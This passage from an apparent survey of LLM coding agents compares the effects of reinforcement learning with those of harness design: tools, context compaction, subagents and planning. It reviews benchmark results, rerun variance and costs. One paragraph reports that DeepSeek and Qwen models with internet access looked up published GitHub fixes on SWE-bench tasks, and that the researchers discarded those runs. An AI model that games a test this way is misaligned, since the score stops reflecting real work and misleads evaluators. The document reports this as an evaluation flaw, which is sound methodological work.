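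Training can even combine the work of several specialist models in one set of weights. Kuaishou's *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes five experts, for software engineering, web development, terminal work, web search and general tasks. Kuaishou trained each separately with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then distilled all five into a single model, which learned to reproduce their behaviour.

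This method is still hard to apply to research reports because no program can reliably judge whether a report is insightful, whereas tests can show whether a bug is fixed. Sang and colleagues warn that rewarding outcomes on the open web may even increase hallucinations, because a model can reach a right answer for the wrong reasons and still be rewarded.

### Scores before and after training

If training is what makes a model an agent, training should raise the model's scores even when the harness stays the same. Several reports from 2026 allow this comparison. Mehta and colleagues tested Kimi K2.7 Code before and after reinforcement learning on 1,700 tasks, keeping the harness the same within each benchmark. Cursor tested Composer 2 and its base model, Kimi K2.5, in the harness that Cursor's own product uses. *ReTerm* (2026) compares a trained 9-billion-parameter model with its base, Qwen3.5-9B.

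| Source | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mehta and colleagues | SWE-Bench Pro (repository problems) | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| Mehta and colleagues | DeepSWE (new features) | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Mehta and colleagues | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Mehta and colleagues | SWE-Marathon (builds lasting hours) | 5% | 25% |
| Cursor | CursorBench (its engineers' own tasks) | 36.0% | 61.3% |
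| Cursor | Terminal-Bench | 47.3% | 61.7% |
| *ReTerm* | SWE-bench Verified | 45.2% | 58.4% |
| *ReTerm* | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 20.2% | 34.8% |

Most of these gains are too large to be noise. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) puts the variation between runs of one model at about 1 point on SWE-bench Verified and Pro and 2 points on DeepSWE, with three or four attempts per task. Mehta and colleagues ran each benchmark only once, so their scores vary more. The untrained model scored 26.5% on DeepSWE in their run, compared with a published score of 31.0% in the same harness. The gain on SWE-Bench Pro is not statistically significant on its own, and the gain on SWE-Marathon is four extra tasks out of 20. The improvement across all the benchmarks together is significant (*p* < 0.001). The researchers work for Surge AI, which also supplied the training tasks, though none of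 those tasks overlapped with the benchmarks.

Other models show gains of similar size. *CodeMidas* (2026) reports a rise from 10.0% to 21.7% on DeepSWE after reinforcement learning, and *SWE-Universe* (2026) a rise from about 32% to 42% on SWE-bench Multilingual. *LEGO-RL* (2026) reports gains of 6.4, 5.8 and 9.4 points on SWE-bench Verified from training the same model in three harnesses.

Cursor's numbers are harder to interpret, partly because the gains came from further pretraining on code as well as reinforcement learning. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1% in Cursor's harness and Composer 2 scored 73.7%. But Moonshot AI had reported 73.0% for Kimi K2.5 in its own tests, so on this benchmark, training may mostly have adapted the model to Cursor's tools.

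Imitation (SFT) and reinforcement learning can each contribute a large part of the gain. In *ExecCritic* (2026), a model had to write tests that failed on a faulty program and passed once the official fix was applied. It succeeded on 22.2% of problems at first, 39.6% after SFT and 62.2% after reinforcement learning. According to the paper, SFT taught the model the basic workflow of exploring the code and submitting a test.

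Mehta and colleagues also compared trajectories on the same tasks before and after training. Before training, Kimi's failures on DeepSWE were mostly near misses, and the median failed run passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. One task listed 20 requirements, including two functions that had to be methods of a particular object. The untrained model wrote both functions but put them in the wrong place, and 16 of 137 tests failed. The trained model passed all 137. Its median number of steps on DeepSWE also fell, from 150 to 98. They conclude that the model already had most of the knowledge and had learned "a way of finishing work".

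### New abilities or more reliable ones

This conclusion bears on a wider dispute over whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to do new things or only makes it do more reliably what it could already do some of the time. Ordinary scores are not enough to resolve it, because a rise from 30% to 60% is consistent with both.

Researchers therefore use pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, pass@*k* is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and after training it solves one 90% of the time and the other never. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 10% to 45%. But with 50 attempts per problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both and the trained model only one.

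Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models solved more with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The researchers read the reasoning behind rare correct answers and found that most of it was sound, so lucky guesses do not explain the result. They also found that the base models already assigned a high probability to the trained models' solutions. Training on a stronger model's output, by contrast, did expand the range of problems a model could solve.

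*Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) likewise describes the limits of the base model as "largely unbreached". One reason it gives is that models learn from their own attempts. In GRPO, for example, a model can't earn a reward for a solution it never samples.

These experiments used single outputs, and Yue and colleagues suggested that the lack of interaction with an environment might explain the result. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a search tool and 64 attempts at each question, with up to five rounds of searching. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. The base model solved 77 of 100 such questions at least once. Training on 200 questions with GRPO raised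 this to 81, while SFT on the same 200 questions lowered it to 73. On mathematics problems without tools, the model solved 84 both before and after training.

The gain of four questions is weak evidence. Training added five questions and lost one, which could easily happen by chance (sign test, *p* ≈ 0.22). The contrast between the two training methods is clearer. The model trained with reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the SFT model missed, and missed only one that the SFT model solved (*p* ≈ 0.02). Failing 64 times also doesn't prove that a question is beyond a model, since a model with a 1% chance of success per attempt would fail all 64 more than half the time. Zhai and colleagues themselves explain the gain as a shift of probability among strategies the base model already had.

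Studies of other agent tasks found similar results. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found that trained models stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew, on tasks that included coding, tool use and database queries. Cursor saw both average and best-of-*K* scores rise during training. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), pass@8 on 270 held-out problems from SWE-bench Verified rose from 46.7% to 51.1% with SFT and then to 60.7% with reinforcement learning. Eight attempts are too few to rule out the base model overtaking the trained one with more attempts, since Yue and colleagues saw this happen only at much higher numbers.

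The length of agent tasks may explain much of the difference. Suppose a task needs 20 good decisions in a row, and the base model makes each one half the time. It completes the task about once in a million attempts, so 256 attempts will almost never include a success. If training raises each probability to 90%, the model succeeds 12% of the time. The trained model can then complete a task that the base model would fail in any realistic test, even though the base model could already make each individual decision. Zhu and colleagues found signs of this on Terminal-Bench. The trained model's individual actions were almost as likely under the base model as the base model's own, but its successful runs as a whole were far more likely under the new weights than under the old.

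The dispute is therefore partly about what counts as "able". A language model gives almost any sequence of text some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts any model could complete nearly every task. The practical question is how many attempts a user can reasonably make. For single-output reasoning, Yue and colleagues have good evidence that the base models could already find the answers within a reasonable number of attempts. For long agent tasks, the evidence favours the view that training lets models solve tasks they previously couldn't within such a number, though most of the controlled comparisons use models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

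In the earlier calculation of success over many steps, *p* was the chance of getting a step right at the first try and *r* was the share of errors the agent repairs. Training did more for *r* than for *p* in an experiment by Zhu and colleagues, who put a base model and its trained version in identical situations and compared their next actions. The trained model chose the better action in only 46.8% of situations in a coding task and 42.8% in a grid game called FrozenLake. When the researchers inserted a mistake just beforehand, the figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. Starting from such a mistake, the trained model completed 38.5% of the coding tasks, and the base model 22.9%.

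### What a trained model still needs

The formula π_agent ≡ π_θ overstates the case, because a trained model still needs software to carry out its actions. This is visible in the training objective, where trajectories come from π_θ and the environment *E* together. The probability of a trajectory is a product of two kinds of factors:

*P*(*y*) = Πₜ π_θ(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ) × *P*(*o*ₜ₊₁ | *y*₁:ₜ, *E*)

Here *c*ₜ, *a*ₜ and *o*ₜ₊₁ are the context, the action and the next observation, as in ReAct, and *y*₁:ₜ is the run up to and including that action. Training changes only the first factor. The second depends on the tools and the environment, and the harness determines what goes into *c*ₜ.

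Training takes more software than using the finished model. Kuaishou built a system that runs tens of thousands of isolated environments at once. Cursor maintains a copy of its product's servers so that the model can train with the same tools it will use after training.

A weaker version of the claim is more plausible. Sang and colleagues write that abilities move into the model "progressively", which suggests a scale rather than two separate kinds of agent. At one end, f_pipeline sets the order of the steps, and at the other it only executes the model's choices and returns the results. Current coding agents are close to the latter end. The identity then describes how decisions are divided between f_pipeline and the model.

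Even there, ordinary code still controls some important things, such as when the agent stops. Zhu and colleagues varied the number of turns that a model with 4 billion parameters could take in a coding task, with eight attempts per problem. With the full number of turns, GRPO training raised the model's score from 48.3% to 59.0%. With a quarter of the turns, the trained model scored 29.2%, below the untrained model's 34.0%. The turn limit in the harness thus determined whether the trained or untrained model was the better agent. When they varied the limit during training, the model scored 38.1% with a quarter of the turns and 61.2% with all of them.

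## The view that the agent is the whole system

In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, a turn limit in the harness changed which version of a model did better. People who see the agent as the whole system expect results like this, because they think its memory, planning, context management and control code have effects that nobody could predict by studying the model alone.

### Cognitive architectures and compound systems

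This idea is older than LLMs. For decades, researchers designed cognitive architectures, general plans that specify what kinds of memory an intelligent program has and how it chooses actions. Many were production systems, sets of if-then rules in which a rule fires when its condition matches the contents of working memory. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (CoALA, 2023) applied this tradition to LLMs. An LLM resembles a probabilistic production system because its context makes some continuations more likely than others.

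CoALA puts the LLM at the core of a larger architecture with several types of memory. According to *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025), procedural memory holds the rules that govern behaviour, semantic memory holds facts about the world, and episodic memory records past actions. In the `auth.ts` example, a note that the project stores times in seconds would be semantic memory, and a record of last month's login repair would be episodic. The agent repeatedly proposes, evaluates, selects and executes actions, which are either external, such as running a test, or internal, such as looking something up in memory. A plain ReAct loop skips evaluation and selection and executes whatever the model proposes first.

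A few months later, Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024), in *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, argued that the best results in AI increasingly came from systems with several components, not from single models. One of their examples was Google's AlphaCode 2, which generated a very large number of programs for each contest problem and filtered them. A compound system doesn't have to be an agent; the fixed workflow for `auth.ts` would also qualify. Both works appeared when most agents ran on general-purpose models with little training in long runs of tool use.

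### What varies inside real harnesses

Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and compared them on 12 dimensions. The sample includes Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and mini-SWE-agent, but not Claude Code, whose source code was not public. Earlier surveys sorted agents by whether they use tools, have memory or plan. According to Rombaut, all 13 would fit every one of these labels, although their code differs a great deal:

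| What varies | A simple version | An elaborate version |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Agentless: a fixed pipeline of ten stages | Moatless Tools: a search through a tree of possible actions |
| Tools the model can call | Aider: none, the user selects the files | Moatless Tools: up to 37 |
| Full context window | mini-SWE-agent: the run crashes | Gemini CLI: a summary, then a check for lost information |
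| Models | mini-SWE-agent: one | Codex CLI: four, one of which rates the risk of tool calls |
| Memory between sessions | SWE-agent: none | Codex CLI: a background process extracts notes from past sessions |

Seven of the 13 agents use a ReAct loop as their main structure, but 11 combine that loop or another basic pattern with something else, such as a cycle of testing and repair or several complete attempts. In nine agents, the model chooses the next step. In Agentless and AutoCodeRover, the harness sets the order of the phases, and in Aider, the user directs the work.

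The agents are most alike where the task leaves little choice. Every agent that lets the model direct the work gives the model some way to read, search, edit and run code, even if a single shell tool covers all four. The agents differ most in how they handle a long history, store the state of a run and divide work among models. Rombaut takes these differences as a sign that nobody has found the best solution to these problems. They could also mean that the choice of solution makes little difference to performance, which Rombaut did not test.

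### How the components work

Compaction shortens an agent's history, and the method that takes the least compute is cutting old tool results. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a scheme with two thresholds. If the usable context window is 100,000 tokens, the harness waits until the history reaches 60,000, then replaces bulky old results with short stubs. It saves the originals, which the model can reopen with a tool. If the history still exceeds 85,000 tokens, a separate call to the same model summarises the oldest messages. The system prompt, the task and roughly the last 30,000 tokens stay word for word.

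Harnesses differ in what triggers compaction. Most that write summaries do so once the history reaches a set length, but Cline also gives the model a tool for requesting a summary. Compaction can make a run more expensive, because any change to an old message stops the server from reusing its earlier computation on the prefix. SWE-agent therefore has an option to make such changes in batches.

**Subagents.** A subagent is a second agent loop, with its own history, that the main agent starts for part of the task. In Codex CLI, the model starts one with a tool call, gives it an assignment and waits for the result. A depth limit stops subagents from starting further subagents indefinitely. OpenCode instead offers a few ready-made, specialized subagents with different permissions, such as one that explores the code but cannot use the editing tools by default.

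Rombaut mentions parallel work and specialisation as the benefits of subagents, but they also save context. Suppose a subagent reads 40,000 tokens of code to find where a program checks expiry times, and returns a 200-token answer. The main agent's history grows by little more than 200 tokens. However, the main agent doesn't receive the evidence, so it can't easily detect a wrong answer.

**Planners and executors.** Some harnesses separate deciding what to do from doing it. In Aider's "architect" mode, one model writes a plan and another turns it into edits. Cline has separate modes for planning and acting, and users can choose a different model for each. Using several models is usually a way to save money, since a cheaper one can do the mechanical work.

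The split can also exist within a single model. The harness that Fan and colleagues built prompts the model to write a plan before its first action and lets it revise the plan with a tool. The harness never stores old versions in the history, but it adds the current plan to the input at each step, so the model still has the plan a hundred steps later.

**Rating candidate actions.** Other harnesses generate several candidates and choose among them, which restores the two steps of CoALA's cycle that ReAct leaves out. Agentless independently generates 20 patches by default and submits the most common one. If a model writes the right patch 40% of the time and its wrong patches are all different, the right one will almost certainly win the vote. But if the model writes one particular wrong patch more often than the right one, voting does worse than a single call.

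DARS-Agent makes choices during the run. At certain steps, such as edits, it generates alternatives, and a further call to the model selects one. To return to an earlier branch, the harness resets the environment and repeats every action up to that point. Moatless Tools avoids this by keeping file changes in memory. It scores each step from −100 to +100, uses later scores to update earlier steps, and counts how often it has tried each branch. This is Monte Carlo tree search, for which a standard rule is to continue with the branch that has the highest value of

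mean score + *c*√(ln *N* / *n*)

where *n* is the number of visits to the branch, *N* the number of visits to its parent, and *c* a constant. Suppose *c* is 50, branch A averages 40 over ten visits, and branch B averages 30 over two. The values are about 65 for A and 86 for B, so the search returns to B, which it has hardly explored. An agent like this takes actions that depend on the scoring and the search rule as well as on the model's own preferences. The identity π_agent ≡ π_θ therefore fails for it, even as an approximation.

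### Changing one component at a time

To find out what a component contributes, researchers usually remove it and run the tests again. *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?* (2026) defines the contribution of component *i* as

Δᵢ = Φ(*H*) − Φ(*H*₋ᵢ)

where Φ is the score, *H* the full harness and *H*₋ᵢ the same harness with *i* removed or replaced by something neutral. This works only if the component can be separated from the rest, which is difficult when a single prompt handles planning, reflection and memory together.

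Testing one component alone can also understate its contribution, because the components' effects need not add up. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) tested a 9-billion-parameter model with a ledger and a file of lessons from earlier runs. The ledger alone made no measurable difference, but with both, the model scored 0.092 higher on held-out tasks than the bare model.

**All combinations of five components.** *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) avoided this problem by testing all 32 combinations of tools, planning, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. The main experiment tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, on HotpotQA questions and scored its answers by F1, which measures their word overlap with the correct answers. Over ten repetitions with 100 questions each, the model scored 0.233 with tools alone and 0.177 with all five components (*p* = 0.023).

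Liu also calculated Shapley values, which average a component's contribution over every combination of the others. Tools contributed +0.177 and structured reasoning +0.028, while planning contributed −0.029. The best combination depended on the task. On the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, the combination of tools, reasoning and reflection scored 43%, compared with 24% for all five components and 22% for tools alone.

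Liu calls this "cross-component interference", but the components may not interfere much. A model that adds up five separate effects explains 92% of the variation between combinations, and it predicts left-out combinations better than a model that includes interactions. Much of that fit comes from the large effect of tools, so it is weak evidence of how the other four combine. The finding that some subset always matched or beat the full set is also weaker than it sounds, because luck tends to raise the best of many noisy scores. For example, tools alone scored 0.284 in the first repetition, well above the ten-run average of 0.233.

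Most of the components in this study were prompt instructions, and the model had at most four steps per question. A small model may just have had trouble following several instructions at once. With Llama-3.1-70B, the gap between the best subset and the full set was smaller and not statistically significant. With Claude Haiku 4.5, every combination Liu tried scored between 0.395 and 0.398. The result is good evidence against adding components by default, but the harm seems to shrink with stronger models.

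**Context management.** Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, compared two configurations of one harness on 169 problems from SWE-bench Verified. In the control, the model received the whole history, and the run stopped when the context window was full. In the other, the harness began shortening old tool results once the input filled half the window. It kept the four newest results complete and cut older ones to their beginning and end, halving the permitted length each time a result's age doubled. In one run, it cut a result from 26,684 characters to 512.

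With a window of 20,480 tokens, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved 43 problems in the control and 72 with the new configuration. The advantage depended on how tight the window was:

| Context window | Solved by the control | Solved with the new configuration |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 tokens | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 tokens | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 tokens | 102 | 101 |

Three other models also solved more problems at the smallest window. Devstral, for example, solved 53 instead of 22. However, the new configuration also sent a reminder when the model repeated a failing command or kept reading without making an edit, and it intercepted a few predictable command errors. Lewis did not test the components separately and ran each problem only once per configuration. When Lewis treated whole repositories rather than single problems as the independent units, the rise from 43 to 72 was no longer significant, but a similar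 rise on SWE-bench Pro was significant.

The results with larger windows suggest that the new configuration helped by keeping runs from running out of space. Control runs often ended for that reason, sometimes before the model had made any edit, while the new configuration allowed about twice as many model calls in total. Fan and colleagues found the same pattern with four other models. On SWE-bench Verified, context management raised the success rate by an average of 35.7 percentage points with a 32,000-token window, but by only 2.7 points with a 128,000-token window. Models rarely used the option to reopen old tool results, and it made no difference to accuracy.

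**Planning.** Fan and colleagues also switched their persistent plan on and off while keeping the loop, the tools and the context management the same. These are the results on SWE-bench Verified:

| Model | Solved without plan | Solved with plan | Cost per task without plan | Cost per task with plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6% | 25.2% | $0.02 | $0.09 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6% | 44.0% | $0.25 | $0.34 |
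| Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8% | 65.8% | $3.31 | $2.33 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 69.0% | 68.6% | $4.65 | $3.14 |

Only the smallest model's gain is statistically significant. The plan reduced the share of its runs that ended before it had edited any file from 69% to 28%. The two strongest models hardly ever stopped that early. For them, the plan mostly removed repeated checks after an edit, which cut the cost by about 30% with little change in accuracy. The effect of the same few lines of harness code therefore depended on the model.

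Results for other parts of the harness are just as uneven. In *Learning Meta-Skills for Agent Harness Design in Test-Time AI4AI* (2026), removing the controller that coordinated Gemini 3.6 Flash's work lowered its score on NewtonBench, a test of discovering scientific laws, by 13.4 points. Removing memory and context management lowered it by 2.1 points, which is within the margin of error. *Harness^2* (2026) raised the score of a harness for Gemini 3.5 Flash from 72.4 to 80.8 points on a set of office, web and coding tasks. The improved harness scored 75.5 without its skills and 79.3 without its added prompt material.

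A component that helps in one harness may do harm in another. *HarnessPro* (2026) added individual cost-saving strategies from its own harnesses to a rival system, RHO. Costs fell, but the share of problems solved on SWE-Bench Pro fell too.

The best evidence against large effects comes from commercial agents. Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, changed only the tools available in Claude Code and Codex CLI. One version had the usual set, another had a shell and read-only tools, and the third had a single tool for running code. Success rates stayed within three points of each other. The single-tool version cost between 25% less and 14% more than the cheapest alternative, depending on the agent and the type of task. Strong models seem able to do the same work with quite different tools, provided they can run code.

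### Five harnesses around GPT-4o

Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ReCreate* that the harness limits which problems a model can solve, so part of what looks like a limit of the model is a limit of the harness. They compared five leading open-source agents, all using GPT-4o, on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 GitHub issues. The best agent solved 147 issues, and the other four solved 37 that it missed, for a combined total of 184. All five agents solved only 52 of the same issues.

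The overlap is weaker evidence than it appears, because random variation between runs also enlarges the union. A single harness that always solved 52 issues, solved another 132 half the time and never solved the rest would average 118 issues per run. Across five runs, it would solve 52 + 132 × (1 − 1/32) ≈ 180 issues at least once and 52 + 132/32 ≈ 56 every time. These numbers are close to the real ones, even though the harness is the same in every run. Hao and colleagues report no reruns that would rule out this explanation.

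Chance cannot easily explain the best agent's lead, though. The other four solved between 102 and 119 issues, and in the imaginary example a rerun that solved 147 would be about five standard deviations above the average. So the harnesses probably differed in quality, even if the 37 missed issues are a poor measure of what a better harness could add. GPT-4o is also a 2024 model, now several generations old, and the experiments on planning and tools suggest that newer models depend less on the quality of the harness.

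ReCreate improves harnesses automatically. Claude Opus 4.5 reads an agent's trajectories and test results, works out why the agent failed, and edits the agent's prompts, procedures, tools or memory. In one case, agents committed their changes to the project's version history before submitting them, so the submission was empty. Adding a check before submission raised the success rate by more than two points. Across 13 sets of tasks, GPT-5 mini averaged 66.2% in harnesses edited by ReCreate, against 60.6% with the best competing method. But when GPT-5 mini also did the editing, the results were worse than with human-designed harnesses in most domains. A harness can therefore be good partly because a stronger model edited it.

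### The pair of model and harness

Suppose *S*(*m*, *h*) is the score of model *m* in harness *h*. It can be written as

*S*(*m*, *h*) = μ + αₘ + βₕ + γₘₕ

where μ is the overall average, αₘ the effect of the model, βₕ the effect of the harness, and γₘₕ what is left over for that particular combination. If the interface view is right, βₕ and γₘₕ should be small for any reasonable harness. The system view predicts that γₘₕ is often large, so that neither a model nor a harness has a single score of its own and the right unit of measurement is the pair.

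Fan and colleagues provide a clear example. They ran each model with a full set of tools and with only a shell, and these are the success rates on SWE-bench Verified:

| Model | Full set of tools | Shell only |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 69.4% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6% | 45.4% |

With the full set of tools, Mistral was slightly ahead, by a margin that could be chance, but with only a shell it was 24 points behind. A third of its shell-only runs ended before it had edited a file, compared with 1% of its runs with the full set. On Terminal-Bench, however, where most of the work happens on the command line, Mistral did somewhat better with only a shell. These results count against the assumption behind SWE-bench's Bash Only leaderboard that one minimal harness suits all models about equally well.

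Lewis concludes that evaluations should treat "the model and harness together as the tested solver", and should report the tools, the context limit and the time limit along with the model's name. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, agree, but add that each pair of model and harness needs repeated attempts. They had three agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and measured how often the program ranked a late flight above one that was on time. Replacing the model with a larger one from the same family raised this measure by 0.0152 with an agent called pi, more than twice the gain with either of the other two. The researchers needed 52 runs of each pair to establish this, because results varied more between identical runs than between the pairs' averages. When they tested the same programs on flights from a later year, pi's gain was no longer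 distinguishable from the others'.

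## Does changing the harness change what a fixed model can do?

The simplest way to test how much an agent's performance depends on its harness is a harness swap, in which researchers run one model on the same tasks in two harnesses and compare the scores. The interface view predicts similar scores, while the system view predicts gaps that depend on the model. The comparison is difficult because scores also change when the model, tasks and harness stay the same.

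### Why a swap needs a rerun

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores vary when the same evaluation is repeated. They tested three models in two harnesses on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, at two temperatures (a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token). They ran each combination of model, harness and temperature ten times. The gap between the highest and lowest of the ten scores was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination.

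Scores varied just as much at a temperature of 0, even though always choosing the most probable token should remove chance. Servers process many requests at once, and tiny rounding differences can change which token is most probable. The agent loop magnifies the difference because each output becomes part of the next input. Two runs on the same problem often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and ended with different solutions.

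One of the models, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of the problems on average in a harness called R2E-Gym. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% in all five, so for more than a third of the problems, the result of a single run depended partly on chance.

If a score has a standard deviation of σ between runs, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of σ√2. With σ = 1.5 points, that is 2.1 points, so two identical setups will differ by more than 3 points about one time in six. To detect a true difference of δ four times in five, researchers need roughly

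*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²

runs of each setup, where 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold and 0.84 from the four-in-five chance. This gives about 9 runs for a 2-point difference and 36 for a 1-point difference, the same numbers that Bjarnason and colleagues reached. Most published comparisons use one run.

An experiment that swaps harnesses therefore needs a control that reruns the same model in the same harness on the same tasks. A difference in performance between two harnesses is evidence about the harnesses only if it is larger than the differences between reruns.

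### Seven models in three harnesses

Liu and Han (2026) built the experiment in *What Does a Harness Buy?* around this control, running seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and the shell-only mini-SWE-agent. Claude Code and OpenCode have separate tools for reading and editing files, long system prompts and automatic compaction. All three harnesses had a 300-step limit and otherwise ran largely as their developers ship them.

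The agents had no internet access. In earlier runs with access, DeepSeek and Qwen models looked up the published fix on GitHub in 312 of 439 attempts. They passed 96% of the time when they did this, compared with 71% when they never used the network. Liu and Han discarded all of these results. With internet access, a harness with a good web tool could have scored higher by finding the published fixes.

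They divided SWE-bench Verified into the 45 hardest problems, which human annotators had expected to take more than an hour, and 447 others. (They dropped eight that could not be checked offline.) These are the numbers of hard problems solved, with one number for each run:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 10 | 11, 11 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 18 | 19, 20 | 17, 14 |
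| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22 | 21, 23 | 19 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20, 18 | 22, 19 | 18, 18 |
| HY4-Preview | 26, 24 | 23, 24 | 21, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 24, 23 | 27, 27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 36, 37, 36 | 38 |

Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode each came first with two of the seven models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied for first on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Averaged over all seven models, the largest difference between two harnesses was 1.5 points, which could easily be chance. With HY4-Preview, for example, mini-SWE-agent beat OpenCode by five problems, or 11 points, in the first run, but all three harnesses solved 24 problems in the second.

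Four of the models also attempted the larger set. Their average scores with Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points (90% interval −0.9 to +1.2), although Claude Code sends the most text with each step and mini-SWE-agent the least. The intervals for single models are wider. In eight of the twelve comparisons, the 90% interval stayed within 5 points of zero.

Even with several hundred problems, a single run can give a misleading picture of how harnesses compare. In the first run with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, no two harnesses differed by more than 0.2 points. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.024). With both runs combined, the difference was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

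Liu and Han also counted the problems whose outcome changed between two runs. On the hard set, the median share of outcomes that changed was 13% for a rerun, 13% for a harness swap and 26% for a model swap. The agents' choice of files to edit followed the same pattern. On a scale where 1 means that two attempts edited exactly the same files, reruns scored 0.80, harness swaps 0.79 and model swaps 0.74. No harness seemed to have problems that only it could reliably solve. In twelve cases, only one of two harnesses solved a problem in each of the two runs. It was the same harness both times in five of those cases and a different one in seven.

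The bounds on the scores are better evidence that harnesses are interchangeable than the equal 13% rates of changed outcomes, because those rates ignore the direction of the changes. A 13% rate could mean that 6.5% of outcomes change in each direction, which leaves the scores equal, or that 10% change one way and 3% the other, which puts one harness 7 points ahead. Similarly, with Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 9 points below mini-SWE-agent on the larger set, even though no harness swap with either Qwen model there changed more than 16% of outcomes, compared with 13% for a rerun.

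Those bounds depend on the number of problems. Two runs on the hard set give different results on about six problems, so the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about √6 ≈ 2.4 problems, or 5 points. On that set, a true difference of 13 points would be statistically significant only about half the time. With 445 scored problems, the experiment would detect a true difference of about 5 points four times in five. For a single model, it could easily have missed a gain of 3 points, which a developer would be very happy to get.

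### When the harness mattered

With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode solved 70.1% of the larger set, against 78.2% in Claude Code and 79.3% in mini-SWE-agent. The trajectories suggest that OpenCode scored lower because it limits a single response to 32,000 tokens and does not ask the model to continue after a cutoff. This model sometimes reached the limit in the middle of its reasoning, which ended 34 runs, and 33 of them failed. Most had not edited any file. Claude Code also cut off responses in 52 runs, but it prompted the model to continue, and only one run ended at the limit.

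Two follow-up tests only partly supported this explanation. On the 73 affected problems, quadrupling the limit raised the number of successful attempts from 86 to 99 out of 146 (*p* = 0.076). On 41 problems, giving OpenCode the same message that Claude Code uses to resume a run raised the success rate from 58.5% to 63.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. All 41 problems had failed in the first run, yet 58.5% of attempts succeeded when Liu and Han reran them in unmodified OpenCode, so even failures with an obvious cause in the harness were partly due to chance.

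OpenCode also had the largest lead of any harness, 14 points over mini-SWE-agent on the hard problems with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. It solved 27 problems in each run, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. On the larger set, OpenCode's lead with the same model was less than 2 points. The 14-point lead is probably an overestimate, since it is the most extreme of 21 differences on a small set. Still, OpenCode's performance relative to each of the other two harnesses varied between models by more than chance would predict (*p* = 0.013 and 0.019, without correction for multiple tests). So the average effect of a harness (βₕ) was close to zero, but the extra effect of a particular model-harness pair (γₘₕ) was sometimes large.

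Settings outside the harness can also change the comparison. When Liu and Han switched off the reasoning that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B writes before it answers, its success rate on the hard problems fell from 31% to 20% in mini-SWE-agent but rose slightly in the other two harnesses. Another setting is the size of the context window. Lewis found the large gain from context management with a window of about 20,000 tokens, whereas the Qwen models here had 131,000. Even so, 11 of Qwen3.8-27B's 45 hard runs in mini-SWE-agent overflowed the window. The other harnesses compact the history, but they solved only three of those 11 problems.

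Individual parts of a mature harness mattered little for a strong model. Claude Opus 5 solved 35 or 36 of the hard problems in normal runs of Claude Code. It solved 36 and 37 without the file-editing tools, 34 without the shell, and 34 in a year-old version of Claude Code.

### Differences in cost

The harnesses differed more in cost than in success, though the cost difference again depended on the model. With Claude Opus 5.5 on the hard problems, the most expensive harness cost 8% more per attempt than the cheapest. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost three to four times as much as OpenCode. Over two runs with that model, 41 of 90 attempts succeeded in Claude Code and 36 in OpenCode, a difference that could be chance. But each solved problem cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode.

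The cost depends on the text that the harness sends with every call, the amount each step adds to the history, and the number of steps. Fixed text of *P* tokens adds *nP* to the earlier formula for the input of a run with *n* steps of *k* tokens, which gives roughly

*nP* + *kn*(*n* + 1)/2

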